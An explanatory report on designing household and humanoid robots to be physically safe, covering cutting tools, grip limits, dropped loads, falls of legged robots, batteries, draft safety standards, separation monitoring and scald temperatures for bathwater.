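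PhysOrg reports that the researchers had reservations about ever training robots to use knives in the home. Haddadin's later book chapter *Sharp and Acute Contact* (2014) argues that useful robots must be able to handle dangerous tools, for tasks from slicing bread to a craftsman's work. Both positions are reasonable. A household that wants its robot to cook from raw ingredients needs something that cuts, but the robot may not have to hold it.

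### Edges that nobody meant to be sharp

Many of the hard objects in a home have edges and corners, though most are not blades. Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026) say in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* that the contact limits in the current industrial standard do not cover edged or pointed contact. They have been measuring what edged and pointed objects do to pigs' feet, which resemble human hands.

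In *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects* (2024), Kirschner and colleagues dropped weights with edged and pointed tips onto 351 pig dew claws, used as substitutes for fingers, and 117 chicken drumsticks. The specimens could not move away. *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024) instead used two pendulums, one representing the robot and the other a hand that was free to recoil.

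The 2026 study used the same kind of pendulum for 1,080 glancing blows, at speeds of 1 to 2 metres per second and angles of 45 and 70 degrees. The aluminium tips were a 90-degree wedge, an unfinished 90-degree edge and a sheet 1.6 mm thick. About 11% of the blows at 45 degrees and 19% of those at 70 degrees broke or scraped the skin or damaged a tendon. Kirschner and colleagues then worked out how much kinetic energy the robot's side could have before the skin was cut or scraped. The last column of the table gives the corresponding speed for an arm with an effective mass of 5.5 kg, such as the Franka Panda.

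| Shape of the tip | Highest energy without a cut or scrape | Equivalent speed at 5.5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Wedge | 2.68 J | 0.99 m/s |
| Thin sheet | 1.10 J | 0.63 m/s |
| Unfinished edge | 0.78 J | 0.53 m/s |

These speeds are too high to use as limits. Head-on blows did the same damage with less than half the energy, which would lower the speed for the unfinished edge to below about 0.37 metres per second. That edge made some cuts at the lowest energies tested, so the true threshold may be lower still. Kirschner and colleagues also expect human skin to be no tougher than pig skin.

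At this effective mass, an arm moving at 0.10 metres per second has about 0.03 joules of kinetic energy, far below all three thresholds. A slow robot can probably still carry a baking tray past someone's free hand without cutting it, provided its motors don't keep pushing after contact. This conclusion does not extend to knives, because none of the three tips was as sharp as a kitchen knife.

Kirschner and colleagues count even a paper cut as an unacceptable injury, in line with current standards. They say the limits could change if roboticists came to accept small, rare cuts. People who cook accept such cuts from their own knives but may be less willing to accept them from a robot.

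### Grippers that cannot squeeze hard

A designer can cap the grip force in at least three ways. An inherent measure is to use a motor small enough, and gearing low enough, that the fingers can't squeeze harder than the cap. A slip clutch is a passive measure that lets the drive turn without tightening the fingers further once the torque reaches a set level, but it may wear or stick. A software limit on a stronger motor is an active measure, and a fault could let the motor apply its full force.

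A hand capped at 60 newtons per finger would still be useful. With a friction coefficient of 0.4 and a safety factor of 2, it could hold about 2.4 kg, roughly the payload of the light ARMADA arm. With rubber fingertips that have a coefficient of 1, it could hold about 6 kg and open the stuck lid, though with almost no margin. It could not hold a heavy casserole by one handle or use pliers properly. It could still stab someone, because the force behind a knife comes mainly from the arm and the grip only has to keep the handle from slipping.

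Some industrial robots have a similar device between the arm and the tool. Haddadin and colleagues tested a 54 kg KUKA robot whose tool flange breaks away and triggers an emergency stop when the contact force is too high. The robot's effective mass was 12 kg, but when the flange gave way, only the 1.4 kg flange and test head contributed to the impact. The calculated risk of head injury was even lower than for DLR's lightweight arm. However, the force at which the flange breaks away has to be higher than the force needed for the job, so a flange that stays rigid while the robot chops a pumpkin would probably also stay rigid if the robot stabbed someone.

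Soft grippers have fingers of silicone or a similar material that bend around an object, often when a pump inflates them. They spread their force widely and suit fruit, cups and toys. They also reduce the risk of damaging an object while holding it, as happens in Sinha and colleagues' example of a robot that picks up a bag of chips but crushes the contents. But soft fingers position objects less precisely, apply less twisting force and puncture easily, so they are poorly suited to keys, screws and broken glass.

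An underactuated hand has fewer motors than joints. One motor might pull a tendon that runs through a whole finger, so the finger curls until it fits the object. This makes the hand simpler and lighter and helps it spread the load without elaborate control. But the design does not limit the force, so a strong motor can still crush a person's hand. The robot also cannot move each joint separately, which makes it harder to turn a pen or button a shirt.

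Suction avoids pinching because the cup holds an object from one side. Air pressure and the size of the cup also physically limit how hard it can pull. A cup 5 cm across that removes half the air pressure can pull with about 100 newtons, and a perfect vacuum would only double this. Suction works well on plates, boxes and windows, but poorly on towels, bread and anything rough or full of holes.

None of these hands can do every household job. A robot could swap between them, but swapping takes time and requires a connection that may fail. A robot with both a soft hand and a stronger one has to choose the right one for each job, and people nearby face a greater hazard while it uses the stronger hand.

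### Keeping blades away from fingers

Designers can make some cutting tools safer by limiting the width of the opening that leads to the blade. A limit on pressure would not work, because a blade pressed hard enough to cut food can also cut skin. Parcel tape is a fraction of a millimetre thick, and even a small child's finger is several millimetres across. A cutter with its blade at the back of a 2 mm slot can therefore open parcels and plastic packaging but can hardly reach a finger.

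The same idea is harder to apply to food, because a carrot is thicker than a finger. A food processor instead keeps fingers away from the blade with a long, narrow feed tube and a plastic pusher for the last piece. The lid and tube are passive protection, and there is usually also an active one, a switch that stops the motor if the lid is off.

Another option is to lock the tool to a holder. A knife could be hinged to a chopping board like the blade of a paper guillotine, with a guard around it and a handle for the robot to push. The blade would move along only one path and stay attached to the board. The robot could slice bread and carrots, but it could not peel a pear or carve a joint at the table. A power tool could have a socket that supplies electricity only when the tool is in its stand, which would suit a workshop with fixed drilling and sawing stations.

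In process-safety terms, these enclosures are passive measures, because they leave the blade as sharp as before. Their main advantage is that the robot no longer carries a bare knife through the rest of the home.

If a food processor does the cutting, someone still has to take out the blade and clean it. If the robot does this, it is again holding a sharp object near people. A bowl that could go into the dishwasher with the blade locked inside would avoid the problem. The household could also buy sliced bread and chopped frozen onions, so that the cutting happens in a factory with properly guarded blades.

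A general-purpose hand can still pick up the family's kitchen knives. A kitchen knife's handle is so similar to a wooden spoon's that a hand unable to hold one could not hold the other. Better gripper design cannot solve this, which leaves locking the knives away or forbidding the robot to touch them.

### Dropped and hot loads

Limiting the arm's speed does not limit how fast an object falls if the robot drops it. A jar that falls from a worktop 90 cm high lands at 4.2 metres per second, whether the arm was moving at 10 cm per second or standing still. At that speed, a 1 kg jar has almost 9 joules of kinetic energy.

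Haddadin and colleagues cite 2.52 joules per square centimetre as the threshold for tissue injury where bone lies close under the skin, as on the scalp and kneecaps. If the jar's rim hits the top of a foot over an area of 2 cm², it delivers about 4.4 joules per square centimetre. A 200-gram knife falling from the same height has about 1.8 joules, more than twice the energy at which the unfinished edge began to cut pig skin.

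The simplest way to reduce this hazard is to carry things lower. Dropped from half a metre above the foot, the same jar would land with just under the energy that causes injury. A robot on wheels could also put loads on a tray or shelf on its base, where their weight holds them in place without any grip. It would still have to lift plates into high cupboards, where one could fall on someone's head. A household could reduce that risk by moving its heavy dishes to the lower cupboards.

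Hot liquids are dangerous in smaller amounts and at lower speeds. A robot that makes tea can heat one 250-millilitre cup at a time instead of a full 1.7-litre kettle, which cuts the largest possible spill by 85%. A dispenser that fills the cup where it stands would also remove the need to lift the kettle. For soup, a pan with a locking lid gives passive protection, though the cook can't stir it with the lid on.

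A protective stop can spill a drink the robot is carrying, so moving slowly makes stops safer as well as collisions. When a cup slows down, the liquid rises at the front wall by roughly the cup's radius times the deceleration divided by *g*. Suppose a cup has a radius of 4 cm and is filled with tea to 1 cm below the rim. If the arm is moving at 0.5 metres per second and stops in a tenth of a second, the deceleration is 5 metres per second squared and the tea rises by about 2 cm, enough to spill towards whoever triggered the stop. If the arm is moving at 0.1 metres per second and stops in the same time, the tea rises by less than half a centimetre, or somewhat more with sloshing.

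### When the power fails

No single response to a power failure is safe for everything a gripper might hold. A spring that opens the fingers frees a trapped hand but drops a pan of hot oil. A screw drive that locks the fingers in place keeps hold of both. A motor with low gearing may go limp, which has much the same effect as opening the fingers. A suction cup lets go as air leaks in, though a valve and a small vacuum tank can delay this.

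For light objects, a designer can avoid the dilemma by using a weak spring to keep the gripper's fingers closed. A spring that presses each gripper finger inward with 25 newtons would hold the 1 kg jar without power. A person could pull out a trapped finger with about 20 newtons if the friction coefficient is 0.4, although rubber tips on the gripper would make this harder.

Any spring strong enough to hold a heavy pan would also trap a hand painfully. The robot could instead support the pan from below with a hook or a fork, which doesn't need a tight grip. This works only while the arm stays up, which requires brakes or some other way to hold the joints without power.

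## Falls, emergency stops and stored energy

When the power fails, a robot's brakes can hold up a pan of hot oil as long as the robot stays upright. An arm bolted to a worktop or a robot on a broad wheeled base will stay upright without power. A two-legged robot balances by constantly adjusting its joints, so it needs power even to stand still. Cutting the power, which makes most machines safe, can therefore make it fall on someone.

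### Static and active stability

A robot's support polygon is the area inside a string stretched around all the points where the robot touches the floor. If its centre of mass is above that area, the robot can stand with its joints locked and its power off, which engineers call static stability. ISO's draft standard *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* uses "actively controlled stability" for a robot that needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The term covers robots that balance on two wheels, so a robot with wheels is not necessarily statically stable.

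A two-legged robot standing motionless with locked joints is statically stable too, but only just. To tip over, its centre of mass first has to rise as it passes over the edge of the support polygon. If the centre of mass is at height *h* and a horizontal distance *b* from that edge, tipping a robot of mass *m* takes an energy of

*mg*(√(*h*² + *b*²) − *h*)

The table uses illustrative dimensions for a 70 kg robot.

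| Robot | Height of centre of mass | Distance to the edge | Energy needed to tip it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two legs, joints locked | 0.9 m | 0.12 m | 5.5 J |
| Wheeled base, arms and load raised | 0.9 m | 0.30 m | 33 J |
| Wheeled base, arms and load low | 0.5 m | 0.30 m | 57 J |

A modest shove is enough to tip a legged robot over its toes. In mid-stride, its centre of mass may be outside the support polygon, in which case it falls without a push.

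### What happens after a stop

Engineers classify stops by what happens to the power. A category 0 stop cuts it immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the motors powered while the machine slows down and then cuts the power, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. A category 2 stop leaves the power on.

A fixed arm can usually cope with any of these. When the power goes off, springs apply the brakes and hold the arm in place, although it may keep someone pinned.

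A wheeled robot has to slow down before it locks its wheels, because it tips forward if its deceleration exceeds *gb*/*h*. The limit for the wheeled robot in the table is 5.9 metres per second squared with its arms low and 3.3 with them raised. If it brakes from 1 metre per second at half the lower limit, it stops in about 30 cm and can then switch off.

A two-legged robot has no stable resting state while it is on its feet. A study group at the engineering association IEEE warns that designers must assume a locked pose is unstable (Prather and Keller, 2025, *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*). A robot of average height that stiffens one degree past its balance point will be leaning by twenty degrees little more than a second later. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), too sudden a halt can itself push the robot beyond what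 its balance controller can correct, depending on where the robot is in its stride.

The American company Agility Robotics ran into this problem with Digit, its two-legged warehouse robot. The company says in *Built for the Real World* that it added an external safety controller to an early version, but this created a new hazard because the robot would fall if communication failed. Agility then put a safety controller on board and gave Digit a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling over (Heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*). To stay safe after the power goes off, the robot also has to reach a pose it can hold unaided, such as sitting. Agility still kept these robots behind barriers.

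Researchers are trying to predict when a stop will work. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes keeping the robot in states from which a fallback controller can reliably bring it to a stable rest. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) adds a choice between stopping upright and falling in a controlled way. In simulation, its method stopped a Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid, in 96.4% of 179,650 trials that started from motion-capture poses unlike those used in training, though ordinary walking may be easier to stop.

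The main safety functions of an industrial robot have to reach performance level d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. For a robot that makes one protective stop an hour, this would mean less than one failed stop in a million. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* reports that nobody has established a failure rate for the balancing software. In the meantime, it recommends limiting walking speed and the number of stops, and treating a fault in that software as a fall hazard that needs physical protection. The number of stops matters most in large fleets. If 500 robots each stop 20 times a day and one stop in 10,000 fails, one robot falls every day on average.

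### The energy of a fall

A falling robot releases at most *mgh* of energy. A 70 kg robot with its centre of mass at 0.9 m releases about 620 joules, and a 30 kg robot with its centre of mass at 0.8 m releases about 235. The true figures are slightly lower because a fallen robot's centre of mass is still a little above the floor.

The contact model for collaborative robots allows a brief blow to an adult's chest to transfer up to about 1.6 joules. The heavier robot's fall releases almost 400 times as much energy, and the lighter robot's about 150 times as much. But the limit is based on pain rather than injury, and the floor and the robot's own body absorb part of the fall's energy.

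Haddadin and colleagues cite a better guide, a threshold of 2.52 joules per square centimetre for tissue injury over shallow bone. If a quarter of the energy reaches someone through a hard elbow with a contact area of 10 cm², the lighter robot delivers more than twice the threshold and the heavier one about six times. Reducing the mass to 30 kg therefore makes a fall much less severe but not harmless.

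Prather and Keller report that the average humanoid is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg. If a robot of that size topples stiffly, like a uniform rod, its head is moving at about 5 metres per second when it falls to 80 cm above the floor, roughly the height of a one-year-old. Limiting the speed of the robot's motors does not change this, because gravity drives the fall.

The robot can also do harm after it has fallen. A 66 kg machine weighs about 650 newtons, and a quarter of that weight resting on an adult's chest exceeds the sustained contact limit of 140 newtons. The study group is particularly concerned about a robot trapping a pet, a toddler or an old person.

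*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorted 126 recorded events in work with humanoids into twelve types of accident. The most common type was a robot falling onto a person, with 18 events, compared with 15 for blows from an arm or torso. These counts do not measure how often a robot falls per hour of use.

### Wheels in place of legs

Replacing legs with a broad, low, wheeled base removes most of the fall hazard, whatever software the robot runs, and simplifies the emergency stop. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) describes legged humanoids as less predictable and riskier near people than similar robots on wheels.

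A two-legged robot can climb stairs, step over toys, turn in a narrow gap and recover from a push by taking a quick step. According to New Equipment Digest's *Digit*, an older version of the Digit robot could cross grass, rocks and kerbs. A wheeled base needs a fairly flat floor, and it must be wide or heavy for the robot to reach high shelves without tipping.

A wheeled robot can do most household work, including cooking, washing up and laundry, on one floor, but it cannot take the clean clothes upstairs. Stairs are also where a fall is most dangerous. A 70 kg robot that falls down a flight 2.6 m high releases about 1,800 joules on top of the energy of toppling over, and there may be someone below. For a robot that has to use the stairs, the fall hazard is nearly inseparable from the task.

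A household could avoid the risk of a legged robot falling on the stairs by using a wheeled robot on one floor and carrying the laundry up themselves. Buying a second wheeled robot for upstairs would cost more but leave less for people to do. A wheeled robot could still roll off the top step, so it would need a stair gate or a sensor that detects the drop. On a building site or in a warehouse with many steps, legs may be worth the extra risk.

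### Lighter, lower and kneeling robots

If a robot must have legs, its designer can still reduce *m* and *h*. Halving either one halves the energy of a fall. But this reduces the robot's payload or reach, and a shorter robot also topples faster, which leaves its controller less time to react. Any load the robot carries adds to the energy. Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, can lift 50 pounds (about 23 kg). Held a metre above the floor, that load has about 220 joules of potential energy, nearly as much as the 30 kg robot.

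Digit 5 also lowers itself when people come near. When its sensors detect someone, it can move away, stop or sit. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which it drops to its knees as someone comes round a corner. Lowering the centre of mass of a 70 kg robot from 0.9 m to 0.45 m cuts the energy of a fall to about 310 joules. Kneeling also makes a fall less likely because more of the robot touches the floor.

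Kneeling is an active measure, and it takes time. If a robot needs two seconds to kneel, someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.2 metres before it is down. A robot 1.6 m tall would therefore have to notice that person almost 5 metres away to finish kneeling before they came within its falling distance. It can't do that at a blind corner without help. Agility is working with FORT Robotics on systems that extend Digit's awareness beyond its own sensors, and on a handheld pendant that lets a manager stop the robot (Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*).

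Kneeling suits a warehouse where people walk past occasionally, but in a family kitchen the robot would spend much of the day kneeling. Agility Robotics describes its aim as sharing a space with people "at a safe distance", so the design does not cover tasks such as helping someone out of a chair. The design also has no safety record yet. A report in August gave December 2026 as the date for the first customer deliveries, and Koetsier's report in October gave 2027.

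### Falling with less harm

Prather and Keller give example levels for how a robot might respond to an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power. The weaknesses in the last column follow from the mechanics of balancing.

| Level | What the robot does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts all power at once | A standing robot collapses |
| 1 | Applies brakes | A locked robot can topple |
| 2 | Curls up and covers its dangerous surfaces | It ignores who is nearby |
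| 3 | Looks around and moves to a safe state | Its sensors and software have to work, and it needs reserve power if the main supply fails |
| 4 | Always moves so that a failure would not endanger anyone | This restricts all its work, and a crowded room may have no safe direction to fall |

At level 4, a robot might lean slightly away from the nearest person while it works, so that it would fall in that direction if it collapsed. This has the considerable advantage that nothing has to act when the power fails, but the robot depends on its sensors to choose the right posture beforehand.

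*SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents software that takes over once a fall is unavoidable. One neural network detects that point, and another then moves the body to reduce the damage. A real Unitree G1 did much better with the software than in an unprotected fall. But the software was designed to protect the robot's expensive parts, and landing on a person can soften the robot's fall. Developers would also have to train it to avoid people.

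Brakes in the arms stop a load from dropping, but they add weight and make it harder to push the arm off someone. Brakes in the legs can make the robot rigid, so it may be better for the knees to give way slowly. An electric motor resists turning when a switch connects its terminals together, even with no battery, so the legs can sink instead of collapsing. This absorbs some of the fall's energy but does not keep the robot balanced.

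Padding works without power or sensors. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) describes tests in which a life-size humanoid, the PM01, fell after slipping, tripping or losing power. A soft protective layer cut the area of the robot's surface under more than 10 megapascals from 675 to 143 cm², and the robot kept working. Ten megapascals is 1,000 newtons per square centimetre, about five times the contact limit for the back of a hand, so the result mainly concerns damage to the robot and gives little information about injuries to people. Prather and Keller also mention air bags, and overhead gantries for hazardous areas. A gantry could catch a falling robot but would be hard to install in most homes.

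### Batteries

The older Digit's battery stored 1,000 watt-hours, or 3.6 million joules, nearly 6,000 times the energy of a 70 kg robot's fall. The battery normally releases this energy slowly, but a cell that overheats or breaks can go into thermal runaway, a reaction that speeds up as it heats the cell. The cell may then catch fire, give off toxic gas and trigger thermal runaway in neighbouring cells.

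Designers can substitute a safer cell chemistry. Lithium iron phosphate cells generally tolerate higher temperatures and release less heat when they fail than the nickel-based lithium-ion cells that give the longest running time. However, they can still give off flammable gas, and they are heavier. At typical values of about 160 watt-hours per kilogram for lithium iron phosphate and 250 for nickel-based cells, a 1,000 watt-hour battery needs 6.3 kg of cells instead of 4 kg.

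A legged robot has to carry the safer battery's extra 2.3 kg with every step, and if the battery is in the chest, that weight adds about 20 joules to a fall. The safer battery is easier to adopt in a wheeled robot, because the extra weight can sit at the bottom of the base, where it makes the robot harder to tip.

A designer can also fit a smaller battery and charge it more often. Claims Journal reports that Digit 5 runs for 90 minutes and charges in nine. At that rate, it could work nearly 22 hours a day. *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* (Ticong, 2026) reports a target of more than 20 hours. If Digit 5's battery is as large as the older one, charging it that fast takes almost 7 kilowatts, and fast charging heats the cells. A household robot doesn't need to work 20 hours a day, so it could carry a quarter of the energy and charge slowly between jobs.

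Legs complicate battery protection too. An electric scooter can disconnect an overheating battery at once, but a standing robot that does so may fall. It needs either a second battery or enough time to sit down before the power is cut.

### The draft standard and its gaps

No published international safety standard covers these robots specifically. ISO is developing one, ISO 25785-1, for legged or wheeled industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability. This part covers the robot itself, and a planned second part will cover integrating it into a workplace. ISO 25785-1 applies only where the public has no access or restricted access, and it excludes household robots, robots that people ride or wear, and hazards from loads such as acids or molten metal.

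ISO lists the document as a committee draft under consultation, stage 30.20. It must next become a draft international standard, which needs approval from at least 75% of the national members that vote, followed by another vote on the final draft (ISO (2026)). Novanta, a company in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that the project began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to mid-2028. Digit 5 will therefore probably be working among people before the standard exists. In *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*, Oitzman (2025) expected that companies could not deploy humanoids safely around people until the standard existed.

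The draft may not settle everything the IEEE group found missing. Prather and Keller report that existing standards have no consistent definition of stability and no test methods for balance as a safety function. Nobody has worked out contact limits for a falling humanoid, and there is no agreement on how stable a robot must be in a given place. The group also doubts that failures per hour are the right measure, because a hard enough push can make a robot fall even when every component is working. It suggests measuring how often the robot succeeds at particular tasks under particular disturbances. There are too many combinations of task and disturbance to test them all, and nobody has shown that a robot that passes the tests will stay upright in a real workplace.

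The group describes one example of a safe distance, a zone around the robot with a radius equal to its height, adjusted for the direction it is moving. It does not recommend this as a rule. For a robot of average height, a circle of that radius covers 8.3 square metres, more than the floor area of many kitchens.

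## Designing the space the robot works in

Designers can remove hazards from a robot's surroundings as well as from the robot itself. They can keep people out of its reach, as factories have done for decades. That doesn't work in a home if the safety zone is larger than the kitchen and the family wants to cook while the robot washes up. Designers can also change the taps, hobs and cupboards so that a bad decision by the robot does less harm.

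### Cages, fixed bases and mechanical stops

Factories usually put a fence around a heavy robot. OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, distinguishes in its technical manual between a robot's maximum space, which is everywhere it could reach, and its restricted space, which is what remains after the designer limits that reach. A smaller restricted space needs less fencing and leaves more floor for people.

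A mechanical stop, such as a steel block in the path of a joint, limits an arm's reach by preventing it from turning any further. An arm with a reach of 1.3 metres that can turn full circle sweeps 5.3 square metres of floor. Stops that hold it to a third of a turn reduce this to 1.8. A software limit can restrict the arm to the same area, but a stop still works when the software commands a full turn, provided it is strong enough to halt the loaded arm at top speed. Stops do not protect people who are still within the arm's reach. If the robot is bolted down, anyone beyond that reach is safe from the arm whatever the software does, although the robot could still throw or drop something.

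A household could mount an arm on a rail above the worktop, where it could reach the sink, hob and dishwasher but not the table where the children eat. The arm could cook and wash up but not collect the laundry.

Walls, posts and fences near a robot can create a hazard because they stop a person from moving away from the arm. ISO 13854, the international standard on crushing hazards, sets minimum gaps of 500 mm for a body, 300 mm for a head, 100 mm for a hand and 25 mm for a finger. A kitchen robot can't stay 500 mm away from everything, because it has to reach into cupboards and close drawers. Its maker can still remove unnecessary gaps, such as the one behind the robot as it backs into a charging dock.

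In 1984 an American die-casting operator crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal from the floor, and the back end of a robot crushed him. Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, reports that the operator had taken a week's robotics course three weeks earlier and apparently thought that end was safe. OSHA describes what appears to be the same accident, in which the robot pinned the worker against a post that the accident report called a "safety pole". OSHA lists the pole's position among the possible causes.

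### Why people enter the robot's space

Many people killed by robots at work were trying to fix or clean something. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths, and the records of 24 of them mention maintenance. The type of maintenance is known for 17 of those deaths, and in 12 it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Records mention maintenance for 8 of the 19 deaths in the first half of the period and 16 of the 22 in the second. The official accounts also became longer from 2011, so better records may explain part of the rise.

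Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, studied 369 robot accidents in Korea between 2009 and 2019. Maintenance accounted for 43% and installation or preparation for 11%. The other 46% happened during operation, in abnormal jobs such as removing debris without properly stopping the robot. The robot caught or crushed someone in 52% of all the accidents and hit someone in 36%.

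The type of injury depends on whether the robot moves around. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) examined 77 severe accidents in the United States from 2015 to 2022. In these accidents, stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso, while mobile robots mostly caused leg and foot fractures. A household robot with arms on a moving base could cause both kinds of injury.

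*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) reports 336 claims involving uncaged robots, 150 involving caged ones, and another 590 in which it was unclear whether the robot was caged. These counts do not show how much protection a cage gives, because nobody knows how many people worked near each kind of robot, so claim rates cannot be calculated. Claims fell by 51% over the 20 years, which Suresh and colleagues think may be partly due to better safety standards, but American workplace injury rates in general also roughly halved.

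A fence works well for keeping out people who have no reason to go inside, but less well for keeping out a technician who needs to fix a jammed machine while the production line waits. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, climbed over a fence that would have cut the robot's power if he had opened it. The robot's arm crushed him, and Posch reports that Urada's colleagues did not know how to switch the robot off.

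A better layout removes the reason to enter the robot's work area. In one OSHA case, a worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Cleaning it caused the sensor to signal the robot to continue, and the robot struck him. If the reflector had been outside the robot's reach, he could have cleaned it safely even in automatic mode. Where people must go inside, factories rely on lockout, in which the worker cuts the power and padlocks the switch.

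Hardly anyone at home will follow a lockout procedure to pull a sock out of a gripper or hair out of a wheel. The maker could put the parts that need cleaning behind a cover that opens only after the user unplugs the battery from the motors. A two-legged robot would have to sit down first so that it doesn't fall when the motors lose power.

### Speed and separation monitoring

Sensors can keep people and robots apart where a fence would be in the way. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops before a person comes within reach. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a common arrangement with three zones. The robot runs at full speed when people are only in the outer zone, slows when someone is in the middle zone, and stops when someone is in the inner zone.

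The inner zone has to be large enough for the robot to stop before the two meet. ISO/TS 15066 gives the minimum gap as

*S* = *vₕ*(*tᵣ* + *tₛ*) + *vᵣtᵣ* + *d* + *C* + *Z*

The person approaches at speed *vₕ* for the time the robot takes to react (*tᵣ*) and brake (*tₛ*). The robot moves at its full speed *vᵣ* while it reacts and then covers a distance *d* while braking. *C* allows for how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it, and *Z* allows for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

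Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot moving towards them at 1 metre per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to brake to a stop at a constant rate. In those 0.4 seconds, the person covers 0.64 metres. The robot covers 0.10 metres while reacting and 0.15 metres while braking, since its average speed during braking is half its initial speed. The gap must therefore be at least 0.89 metres before adding the allowances *C* and *Z*.

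The person's walking accounts for almost three quarters of that distance. A slower robot needs a much smaller gap, mainly because it stops sooner and the person has less time to approach. The table uses the same reaction time and braking force throughout. The last column adds 0.85 metres, the allowance in ISO 13855 (the standard on positioning protective devices) for coarse sensors that may miss an outstretched arm.

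| Robot's speed | Minimum gap before allowances | Minimum gap with a coarse sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 1.92 m | 2.77 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.89 m | 1.74 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.49 m | 1.34 m |
| 0.1 m/s | 0.22 m | 1.07 m |

Published examples of the gap needed between a person and a robot arm vary with what they assume about the robot. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) calculates about 0.8 metres for a small arm moving at 0.5 metres per second. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives only 0.236 metres, before sensor allowances, for a larger arm moving at 5 metres per second. However, the 2021 example assumes the arm stops within 5 cm in a tenth of a second. Braking evenly from 5 metres per second in that time would take 25 cm, which would raise the gap to 0.44 metres.

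A robot that moves at 1 metre per second and has a coarse sensor must stop when someone is within 1.74 metres. In a warehouse aisle, this causes little delay if people only walk past. Each person is that close for about two seconds, so 30 people an hour would stop the robot for little more than a minute in total, plus the time it needs to start again. The robot loses much more time if someone is picking goods from the same shelves.

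In a kitchen 3 metres by 2.5, a circle of that radius around the middle of the room covers all but the corners, so the robot would have to stand still while anyone else was cooking. Slowing the robot to 0.1 metres per second would help only if better sensors also removed most of the allowance for an arm. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes methods that let a robot keep working while a person is about 0.2 metres away, as long as it has continuous measurements of the person's pose. At that distance, the person and robot could share a worktop but could not load a dishwasher together.

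If a child runs at 3 metres per second towards the robot in the worked example, the minimum gap rises from 0.89 to 1.45 metres. A kitchen island may also hide the child until they are very close to the robot.

OSHA notes that companies often combine separation monitoring with limits on contact force. The robot works fast when nobody is near, and when someone approaches, it slows to a speed at which contact is tolerable. This would suit a home better than stopping each time. A family could also let the robot work at full speed at night with the kitchen door shut, and fit a switch that stops the robot when the door opens.

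Speed and separation monitoring is an active measure that depends on the sensors, the computer and the brakes all working. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Siemens engineers describe a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres that combines passive and active protection. A conveyor blocks most of the boundary, and a light curtain guards the open side. If anything breaks the beam, a safety controller signals the humanoid to stop and stand still until someone resets the system. The robot also has its own laser sensor for avoiding obstacles, but the engineers left it out of their safety case because nobody has established how reliable it is. A robot in a home would usually have only its own sensors.

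Industrial standards do not specify what a home robot should do. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 is limited to industrial settings and excludes applications on mobile platforms. ISO's working draft *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots* covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access.

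### Running a warm bath

Keeping people away from the robot does not protect them when the danger is something it has prepared for them. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine a care home in 2036 where a resident tells a robot, "Run me a bath—nice and toasty." The robot has to turn "toasty" into a temperature, mix the water correctly and allow for skin that may be thin or numb. A mistake in any of these could scald the resident.

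The table shows how long water takes to burn skin. The figures come from a Danish standard cited in *Prevent scalding from tap water* (2024), New Zealand government guidance on building.govt.nz. A second-degree burn blisters the skin, and a third-degree burn destroys its full thickness.

| Water temperature | Adult, second degree | Adult, third degree | Child, second degree | Child, third degree |
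|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 °C | Over 60 min | Over 60 min | Over 30 min | Over 50 min |
| 50 °C | 165 s | 300 s | 45 s | 105 s |
| 55 °C | 15 s | 28 s | 3.2 s | 8 s |
| 60 °C | 2.8 s | 5.4 s | 0.7 s | 1.5 s |
| 70 °C | 0.5 s | 1.0 s | 0.14 s | 0.27 s |

A hot bath is around 40 °C, and the guidance recommends 37–38 °C for young children. A limit can therefore be set between the temperature a bath needs and the temperature that burns quickly. Turning down the water heater would be the simplest way to impose this limit, but it could let legionella, a bacterium that causes a serious lung disease, grow in the tank. New Zealand therefore requires hot water to be stored at 60 °C or above.

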